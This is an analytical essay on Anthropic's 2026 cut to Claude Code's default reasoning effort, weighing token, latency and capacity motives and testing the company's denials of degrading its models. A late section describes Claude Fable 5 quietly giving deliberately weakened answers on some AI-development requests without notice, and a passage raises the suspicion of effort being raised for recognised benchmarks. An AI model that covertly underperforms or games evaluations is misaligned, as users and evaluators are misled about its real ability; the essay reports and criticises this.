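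The servers decode many requests together in a batch so that they don't have to read the model's weights separately for each user. Each reading yields one token for every request in the batch. A request with 10,000 tokens of thinking therefore stays in the batch for at least 10,000 readings, taking up memory that another request could use. If Claude thinks for 6,000 tokens instead, the servers can start on someone else's request sooner.

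With less thinking, the user also gets an answer sooner. Epoch AI assumes that people expect at least 35 tokens a second. At that speed, 10,000 tokens of thinking take nearly five minutes and 6,000 take just under three. Long thinking could therefore have made Claude Code seem frozen even if Anthropic had spare computing capacity.

Responses take longer when servers are crowded. In Epoch AI's idealised model, a rack reaches its maximum output at about 870 simultaneous users if each request has 8,000 input tokens. Beyond that point, doubling the number of users halves each user's speed. With 25,000 input tokens, which is closer to what a coding agent sends, the rack reaches its maximum at only 130 users. Some of the delay that Anthropic wanted to reduce may therefore have been caused by scarce capacity.

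Other delays came from faults in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Changelog* for April lists fixes for responses that could hang indefinitely and for retries that caused hangs of several minutes. On 16 April the company withdrew a day-old cap on retries because the cap "traded long waits for more outright failures during API overload". So overload was making some people wait in April, but there is no similar evidence for February, when users began complaining about frozen screens.

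### The size of the saving

Anthropic's postmortem does not give the number of tokens that medium effort saved. Most of the output tokens in a session are thinking, according to 新智元's *全球程序员都在给Anthropic白送钱！官方终于看不下去了* (2026), a Chinese article about an Anthropic post on saving tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that thinking makes up 60% of output tokens, and that medium effort cuts thinking tokens by 40% and changes nothing else. Total output would then fall by 24% (0.6 × 0.4).

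Worse answers would reduce that saving, because users would have to ask again. Each turn now produces 76% as much output as before, so the saving disappears once users need about 32% more turns (1 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 1.32).

This example leaves out input, which can cost far more than output. benvanik includes a table of Vanik's token use, priced at estimated rates for Opus on Amazon's cloud. In March his sessions generated 62.6 million output tokens, which at $75 per million come to about $4,700, or about 11% of the estimated $42,121 total. Almost all the rest was for sending long conversations back to the model. His average request had about 172,000 input tokens and 525 output tokens.

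Cutting output by 24% reduces a bill like this by less than 3%, and about 3% more turns would cancel the saving. These figures alone would hardly justify lowering the effort level.

They probably understate what Anthropic saved, though, because list prices don't match Anthropic's costs. Vanik's totals imply that about 98% of his input came from the prompt cache. At his prices, those cache reads cost roughly $30,000, or 70% of the bill, although servers skip most of the work of processing cached text. Output takes more work in a long conversation, because the chips read the stored conversation as well as the weights at each decoding step. In Epoch AI's model, they read about 20 times as much stored conversation at 172,000 tokens as at 8,500, but Vanik prices output at $75 per million tokens in both cases.

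The logs may also have undercounted output. Anthropic says that until early April, Claude Code's transcripts could record a placeholder for token use instead of the final count. If the true output was twice what Vanik recorded, output's share of the bill would be about 20%. His prices also look too high. Epoch AI estimates that $300 bought about five million output tokens from Opus 4.7, or at most $60 per million. Lowering all his prices by the same proportion would reduce his bill but leave output's share unchanged.

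Vanik is also an unusual customer. His use in March was worth an estimated $1,504 a day, and he paid $400 a month in subscriptions. Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* puts the average for enterprise customers at around $13 per developer per active day, and below $30 for 90% of users. Most of these developers presumably have much shorter conversations than Vanik. If so, output would make up more of their cost, and a cut in thinking would save proportionally more.

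### Whether shallow thinking costs more in the end

Vanik's report argues that reducing thinking raised Anthropic's costs instead of saving money. In its example, one model thinks for 2,000 tokens and solves the problem in one request, while another thinks for 200 tokens per request and needs ten requests. Both generate 2,000 thinking tokens, but the second has to process the conversation ten times, which makes it more expensive to serve.

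This matters a good deal in conversations as long as Vanik's. At his prices, cutting 1,800 tokens of thinking saves 13.5 cents, but sending his average March request once more costs about 26 cents, even if all of it comes from the cache. A single extra request would therefore cost more than the reduced thinking saves. In its training material, Anthropic makes a similar argument for choosing a larger model, which costs more per token but may cost less per task because it may need fewer rounds.

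The report's estimate of how much compute Claude wasted is much weaker than the argument itself. Vanik logged 1,498 requests in February and 119,341 in March, an 80-fold increase. The report attributes a five- to tenfold increase to the extra agents he was running and the remaining 8- to 16-fold to Claude's decline.

February's request total can't be right, because Vanik entered 5,608 prompts that month and a prompt normally causes at least one request. Even at one request per prompt, requests would have risen 21-fold from February to March, and the same allowance for extra agents would leave only a two- to fourfold increase to explain. At March's rate of about 21 requests per prompt, February would have had about 117,000 requests, almost as many as March.

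The output recorded for February is just as implausible. The report attributes 191,000 lines of merged code to that month's requests, but the logs contain only 0.97 million output tokens. That is about five tokens per line, which leaves none for thinking. The report warns that the data for January are incomplete, but not the data for February.

The allowance for extra agents is also little more than a guess. It is based on the number of sessions Vanik ran at once, not on how many requests each session made, and many of the new sessions were long autonomous jobs that used subagents. His busiest day was 7 March, with 11,721 requests, when he was still running everything at full scale. The report dates the collapse to 8 March, after which he cut back. He did not enter many more prompts in March than in February, although he should have had to if, as the report claims, his agents were stalling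 every minute or two until he intervened.

A proper test would give Claude the same tasks at medium and high effort and count all the tokens it needed to reach a correct result. The outcome would vary by task. In Hallie's illustration, high effort generates about seven times as many tokens as a lower level, so Claude could fail several times at the lower level and still generate fewer tokens. Vanik may well be right about difficult work in very long sessions. But Anthropic found in its tests only a slight loss of intelligence on most tasks, which would not cause many retries, so medium effort probably reduced the total load on its servers.

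### Usage limits and capacity

Anthropic also said that medium effort helped subscribers get more out of their usage limits. Those limits exist partly because capacity is finite. Woolf (2026) explains in *What's the deal with all the random weekly quota resets for agents* that five-hour quotas spread usage out so that the servers don't get overloaded. Anthropic tells users that higher effort makes them reach their limits faster and that low and medium effort "stretch your usage further". A subscriber who wants more work from the same allowance is in effect asking Anthropic to use less compute on each task.

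Whether this reduces the total load depends on how subscribers use the extra allowance. Suppose again that output per turn falls by 24%. Someone who never reaches the limit will probably send the same number of requests, so their total output falls by the full 24%. Someone who always uses up the allowance can take about 32% more turns, which leaves their total output unchanged. The change therefore gave the heaviest users the most extra turns, and the capacity it freed came from lighter users.

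Anthropic also had a financial reason to want subscribers to use less. On 6 April, Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported that heavy users had been getting expensive model use at a flat price and that Anthropic was pushing developers towards API billing. A shortage strengthens this reason, because GPU time that subscribers don't use can go to customers who pay by the token.

### Pro and Max subscribers waited longest

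If saving compute on flat-fee plans was part of the reason for medium effort, Anthropic should have been slowest to restore high effort on those plans. The dates broadly fit:

| Date in 2026 | Default effort in Claude Code | Customers affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 March | Medium on the 4.6 models | Max and Team, according to the changelog; others too, judging by the later reversal |
| 7 April | High | API keys, other companies' cloud platforms, Team and Enterprise |
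| 16 April | Xhigh on Opus 4.7 | Anyone using the new model |
| 22 April | High on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Pro and Max |

NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*, a copy of the release note, records the last change, and claudekit's *Claude Code 2.1.117* (2026) gives its date. Pro and Max subscribers who stayed on the 4.6 models therefore had medium effort by default for 49 days, 15 days longer than customers using API keys. Pro subscribers were worst off because they had to select Opus 4.7 themselves, while it became the default model on Max and Team Premium when it came out, as Anthropic (2026) announced that week.

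Anthropic left this delay out of its postmortem. It wrote of the lower default, "We reverted this change on April 7", but that was true only for some customers. It also said that version 2.1.116 had resolved all three issues by 20 April, but Pro and Max subscribers didn't get high effort back until version 2.1.117 on 22 April, one day before Anthropic wrote that all users now defaulted to high or xhigh. A Pro subscriber reading the postmortem would have wrongly concluded that high effort had been the default for the past two weeks.

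The *Claude Code Digest* (2026), a third-party summary of the product's releases, noted the split on 8 April. It concluded that Anthropic "shields its server costs on flat-rate plans" while giving full capability to customers who pay for the compute. This explanation fits API customers, who pay for the model's extra thinking. It fits Team less well, because Anthropic's cost guide lists Team as a subscription plan, although the digest counts it among the customers who pay by usage.

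The split more closely matches Anthropic's peak-hour limits, which also applied to Pro and Max but not to Team or Enterprise. This is the best evidence that capacity influenced the default, at least in deciding who got high effort back first.

But Anthropic could have chosen the same order for its customers' benefit. A day before the first reversal, bcherny wrote that the company would test high effort for Team and Enterprise users, "even if it comes at the cost of additional tokens & latency". Businesses may care more about good code than token use, while Pro subscribers have the smallest allowance and would run out soonest at high effort. Companies also often introduce changes to some customers first.

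Delay, the first reason in the postmortem, is harder to reconcile with this order. Enterprise customers with a frozen screen wait just as long as Pro subscribers, so if Anthropic had lowered the default mainly to prevent long waits, it would have had little reason to treat customers differently by plan. Token use explains the difference better, whether Anthropic was concerned about its customers' usage limits or its own computing capacity.

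### The shorter cache

On 6 March, two days after lowering the default effort, Anthropic made the prompt cache change that seanGSISG took for a hidden cut. According to VentureBeat, the company defended the change by saying that an hour-long cache is not always cheaper than a five-minute one, which is true given the prices.

If a conversation normally costs $1 to process as input, writing it to the five-minute cache costs $1.25, writing it to the one-hour cache costs $2, and reading it back from either costs 10 cents. The short cache is 75 cents cheaper if each request follows within five minutes of the last. If the user takes one ten-minute break, the short cache expires and Claude Code has to write the conversation again for another $1.25. A read from the long cache would have cost only 10 cents, so the short cache ends up 40 cents more expensive overall.

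A short cache therefore suits a subagent that runs for a few minutes and never resumes, but not a developer who stops for ten minutes to read the code. Some subscribers got the short cache by accident because they had turned off telemetry, the usage data that Claude Code sends to Anthropic. Anthropic fixed this on 14 April and added settings for choosing the cache duration.

The change to the cache duration was a separate efficiency measure, since it affects how often the servers reprocess input, not how much Claude thinks. But it shows that the company was looking for ways to save tokens in the same week that it lowered the default effort.

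### Why capacity was probably not the main reason

Users could always choose high effort, and Claude Code remembered the choice between sessions. If Anthropic had urgently needed the compute, it could have removed the option or made high effort count more heavily against the limits. The fact that it did neither is only modest evidence against a capacity motive, because most people stayed on medium. If three quarters of all usage stayed there, the 24% saving in the earlier example would still be 18%. The real saving would depend on who switched, and heavy users were probably the most likely to switch.

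The timing of the reversal is stronger evidence against capacity as the reason. Anthropic restored high effort for Pro and Max subscribers, the last to get it back, about two weeks before it announced the SpaceX deal. It may already have been counting on new capacity, but it kept the peak-hour limits, which it openly attributed to demand, until the deal. If it had lowered the effort level for the same reason, it would probably have reversed both measures together.

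The default for Opus 4.7 is even harder to explain. Anthropic launched the model during the shortage and set its default effort to xhigh, a level above high, even though the model already tended to write more than its predecessor. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* describes medium as suitable for cost-sensitive work and says the model outperforms Opus 4.6 even at that level. Anthropic could therefore have kept Max subscribers on medium, saved compute and still given them a better model.

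By mid-April, however, users were so angry that another low default would have been risky regardless of Anthropic's server capacity, so its choices then are an imperfect guide to its thinking on 4 March. Anthropic has since returned to medium, which its *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* gives as that model's default. The company evidently sees medium as a reasonable default for a capable model and not just an emergency measure.

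The caching bug also gives some reason to doubt that Anthropic had a careful plan to save compute. The bug was an accident, so it can't show what Anthropic wanted, but it caused repeated cache misses that added to the servers' work. A company watching its load closely enough to ration reasoning might have noticed the extra work sooner.

Token use is the best-supported reason for the lower default. It explains why Anthropic chose medium effort, let users opt out, and kept subscribers with limited allowances on medium the longest. Long waits probably contributed, since users had complained about them in February. Limited capacity may have made saving tokens more attractive, particularly on the Pro and Max plans, but Anthropic's decisions in April are hard to explain if capacity was the main reason.

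## What the denial covers, and how it has held since

In its postmortem, Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models." This denial mentions no motive, so lowering the default reasoning effort in March may contradict it even if Anthropic did so mainly to save its customers' tokens. Whether it does depends on what Anthropic means by "models" and "intentionally".

### The model and the product

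On a narrow reading, "our models" means the trained weights and the servers that run them, and the lower default effort level changed neither. Anthropic makes this distinction in the postmortem, where it describes calibrating the effort levels for each model and then choosing one as the default "in the product layer". In the same sentence as the denial, Anthropic also says that the API and the inference layer were unaffected.

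On a broad reading, the promise covers the quality customers receive. Just before the denial, Anthropic writes that it takes "reports about degradation" seriously, and those reports were about Claude Code's work, not its weights. If Claude Code reads fewer files and checks its work less on a difficult job, the customer has a worse product, even if the weights are identical. Anthropic's own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, so it had some warning of this.

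The word "intentionally" is just as ambiguous. It could cover only cases where a company wants its models to be worse, which almost no company ever does, or it could also cover cases where a company foresees a loss and goes ahead anyway. Anthropic accepted a small loss of intelligence in March to get shorter waits and lower token use, so under the second meaning, the change breaks the promise on the broad reading.

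The other two changes in the postmortem don't raise this problem. The repeated clearing of Claude's thinking was an accident, and Anthropic tested the word limits before releasing them and found no loss of quality.

Anthropic probably had the narrow reading in mind. Later in the postmortem, it promises longer trials and broader tests for "any change that could trade off against intelligence", so it expects to consider more such changes. If it counted a trade-off as degradation, planning for these changes would contradict its statement that it never degrades its models.

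Claude gave an answer close to the narrow reading when the analyst Patrick Moorhead asked it about the complaints. According to Axios, Claude replied that Anthropic had made "real configuration changes" that reduced thinking by default, but that the most extreme talk of "secret nerfing" was overstated. Its answer is not independent evidence, because a model has no special access to its maker's decisions. Claude also said that the changes had reached the claude.ai chat service, but Anthropic's postmortem lists only Claude Code, Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK (a kit for building other agents) as affected.

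### Whether a trade-off is a degradation

Anthropic's defenders can reply that every default gives something up. Suppose a user values a piece of work at

*V* = *Q* − *aW* − *bT*

where *Q* is the quality of the result, *W* is the wait, *T* is the number of tokens used, and *a* and *b* are how much the user minds waiting and using up tokens. Higher effort usually increases *Q*, *W* and *T* together. For someone with a small allowance and a screen that seems frozen, *V* could well be higher at medium effort even though *Q* is lower. Anthropic would then have improved the product for that user, and its mistake in March was to underestimate how much other users cared about quality. This fits its description of medium effort as "the wrong tradeoff".

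Critics answer that this makes the promise meaningless. Nearly any cut in quality saves somebody time or money, so a company could always name a benefit and deny that it had degraded anything. A company short of chips might also subtract a term for its own costs, *cG*, where *G* is the GPU time a task takes and *c* rises as chips become scarcer. It would then choose a lower effort level as the shortage got worse, and could still call its choice a trade-off. Customers who suspected rationing wanted to know whether Anthropic had included this cost term, but they can't tell from the denial in the postmortem.

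The critics have a stronger case here because Anthropic changed the default after people had subscribed. When a company chooses a default at launch, nobody has yet relied on a different one. But customers who bought a plan in February got Opus 4.6 at high effort, and in March they got less reasoning under the same name and at the same price. Boris Cherny recognised the difference in his April reply, writing that one of the team's principles was "to avoid changing settings on users' behalf", but that this setting was important enough to justify an exception. *Turning AI Into Light Bulbs* (Maier, 2026) reports that the reply received 90 votes in favour and 544 against on GitHub.

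Maier compares the lower default with the Phoebus cartel, which the largest lamp manufacturers founded in Geneva in 1925. They agreed to limit the life of an ordinary bulb to 1,000 hours and fined members whose bulbs lasted too long. Maier likens that limit to 85, the number behind medium effort. The limit reflected a real engineering trade-off, since a hotter filament gives more light per watt but burns out sooner. For Maier, the scandal was that the sellers settled this trade-off in their own interest and never told buyers that they had made a choice.

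Some of Maier's details are wrong (Stella Laurenzo, who filed the GitHub complaint, works at AMD, not IBM), but the distinction between making a trade-off and hiding it is useful. It favours Anthropic on the effort level, because the company told users about the new default and let them reverse it with one command, while someone who bought a bulb in the 1920s couldn't make it last longer. The bulb comparison fits the word limits and the automatic clearing of old thinking better, because Anthropic didn't announce either and offered no way to opt out.

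Maier also shares the suspicion that a company could recognise public benchmarks and raise the effort for them. Customers can avoid this by testing with private tasks, but a company that makes this kind of promise still depends heavily on their trust. Fortune (2026) wrote on 14 April that doubts about Anthropic's candour were "particularly threatening" because it had built its brand on being more transparent than its competitors.

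It would be more useful for Anthropic to promise that customers get the effort level they choose, and that it will tell them when it changes the default or what a level means. Customers could at least partly check such a promise, though Anthropic has never put it this way. The March effort cut would mostly be consistent with this promise, although Anthropic didn't mention the slight loss of intelligence when it announced the change.

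### The September 2025 denial

Anthropic had been more specific about motive in September 2025, when it wrote on its status page that "we never intentionally degrade model quality as a result of demand or other factors" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*). Willison read this as a direct reply to people who accused the company of making its models worse to save money on serving them.

The notice followed several faults in how Anthropic served its models. Anthropic had already reported bugs that affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Another bug lowered the quality of a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater effect from 29 August. A separate bug affected some Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 requests from 26 August to 5 September. These last two bugs overlapped for ten days, when a Sonnet 4 customer might have run into either, much as the changes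 to Claude Code overlapped in the spring of 2026.

Anthropic had commercial reasons to reassure people. OpenAI was rolling out GPT-5 at the time, and Willison considered it competitive with Claude for writing code.

Anthropic described all the faults in 2025 as accidents, so it could deny degrading quality on purpose without having to explain away any decision of its own. In 2026 it issued a similar denial in a document that also described a deliberate cut in reasoning effort. The new denial replaced "model quality" with "our models", which is easier to read as referring to the weights alone, and dropped the reference to demand.

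| Date | Where Anthropic or its staff made the statement | What they denied | Motive they ruled out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | Status page | Intentionally degrading model quality | Demand "or other factors" |
| 11 April 2026 | Thariq Shihipar's post on X | Degrading the models | Serving demand better |
| 16 April 2026 | Statement reported by Axios | A link between the changes and compute or Mythos | Compute constraints and Mythos |
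| 23 April 2026 | Postmortem | Intentionally degrading the models | None named |

The omission may not be significant. Without the reference to demand, the sentence is in one way broader, because "never" applies whatever the reason. Anthropic had also answered the question about compute a week earlier and may have seen no need to repeat itself. But the postmortem was its fullest and most widely read account of the episode, and anyone who read only that would not have learned whether a compute shortage had influenced the default.

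The statement to Axios therefore matters more than the denial in the postmortem. If evidence emerged that Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort to save GPU time, the statement to Axios would be false, but the postmortem's denial could still be true on its narrow reading, since the weights and servers were unchanged.

### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic tested the limits of its promise again in June 2026, this time for a reason unrelated to demand. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its more capable Mythos 5, with restrictions on several kinds of request. When a request touched on restricted areas of cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic passed it to a less powerful model and showed the user a notice. For some work on developing AI, it did something different. Fable 5 still answered, but with what the system card called "interventions to limit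 Claude's effectiveness", and the user saw no notice. (A system card is the document in which a company describes a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards.)

Fortune (2026) reported on 10 June that critics objected particularly to the secrecy. They expected a tool either to do what they asked or to tell them it wouldn't. Someone who received a deliberately weakened answer might spend hours looking for a mistake in their own work, or conclude that the model could not do the task.

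Anthropic had disclosed the limits in the system card but did not tell users when it applied them, so even a careful reader could not have known which answers were weaker as a result. In March, by contrast, users could see their effort level on the screen and raise it.

Saving compute can't have been much of a motive. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Even if those requests normally needed ten times the average compute and Anthropic had used none on them, it would have saved only 0.3% of its serving compute. The reported purpose was to restrict help with certain AI research.

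The Fable 5 limits are still a clearer case of intentional degradation than the March effort cut. In March, Anthropic accepted lower quality as a side effect of faster and cheaper answers, whereas the June limits were meant to make answers less effective. On the broad reading, this contradicts the company's April statement. It also conflicts with the 2025 wording, since a safety policy is surely one of the "other factors" that Anthropic said never led it to degrade quality. Even the narrow reading may not resolve the conflict, because it would allow an extra instruction in the prompt but not an intervention in the model's computation on the server.

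Anthropic could argue that refusing dangerous help is not degradation, and few people would call a model broken because it won't assist with a cyberattack. That argument works for an open refusal, but it is much less convincing when the model appears to help and the user can't tell that the answer is deliberately worse.

After the criticism, Anthropic agreed to make the limits visible. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Anthropic's classifiers screen each prompt for subjects including AI model engineering before it reaches Fable 5. A flagged prompt is refused or sent to a weaker model.

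Visible limits can also make a model harder to evaluate. According to the same article, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or Anthropic routed those prompts to Claude Opus 4.8. But the evaluators could report that their results were incomplete. If Fable 5 had given worse answers to the same prompts without any notice, they might have published the low scores as a measure of its ability.

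### Reports in August that "high" had become "low"

If true, the complaint that surfaced in August 2026 would be more serious for subscribers than the lower default in March. BriefTea's *Why Claude AI's 'high effort' now feels 'low'* (2026), a sixty-word news summary dated 23 August, describes an alleged A/B experiment in which "high" effort supposedly behaved like the old "low" for some users. BriefTea reports that the experiment affected Claude Code versions 2.1.236 and later and did not include Opus 5.

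In March, anyone who selected high effort still got it. In the experiment described in August, users who had deliberately chosen high would have received much less reasoning while the menu still showed high, so they would have had no setting to change back. *Anthropic Quietly Moving the Goalposts Again* (claudenews, 2026) objected on the same day that developers need a named setting to mean "roughly the same thing from one day to the next". Otherwise they may blame their own code for a fault on Anthropic's side.

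A change like this is technically possible, since Anthropic could keep the label "high" and send a lower effort value with each request.

There is little evidence that Anthropic did this. The comment by claudenews cites a single post on X and qualifies its claim with "if the reports are accurate". BriefTea says only that Anthropic is "reportedly" running the experiment, and may have relied on the same post. Neither includes measurements or a response from Anthropic. These sources establish that at least one user reported the change, but not that the experiment took place, how many people it affected or why Anthropic would have run it.

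Users could have tested the claim fairly easily by running the same task repeatedly at high effort in an affected version and an older one, with the same model, and comparing the token counts. A drop from high to low effort should reduce the number of tokens by enough to show up after a few dozen runs. If Anthropic had assigned only some sessions to the experiment, the counts from the newer version should have fallen into two distinct groups.

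If such a test had confirmed the reports, Anthropic could have defended itself only on the narrowest reading of its promise, perhaps by describing the experiment as one of the "gradual rollouts" it had promised in April for changes that might reduce intelligence. But it had introduced those rollouts to catch problems earlier, and had set up its @ClaudeDevs account to explain product decisions. An unannounced experiment that changed what a setting meant would have repeated much of what users had complained about in the spring.
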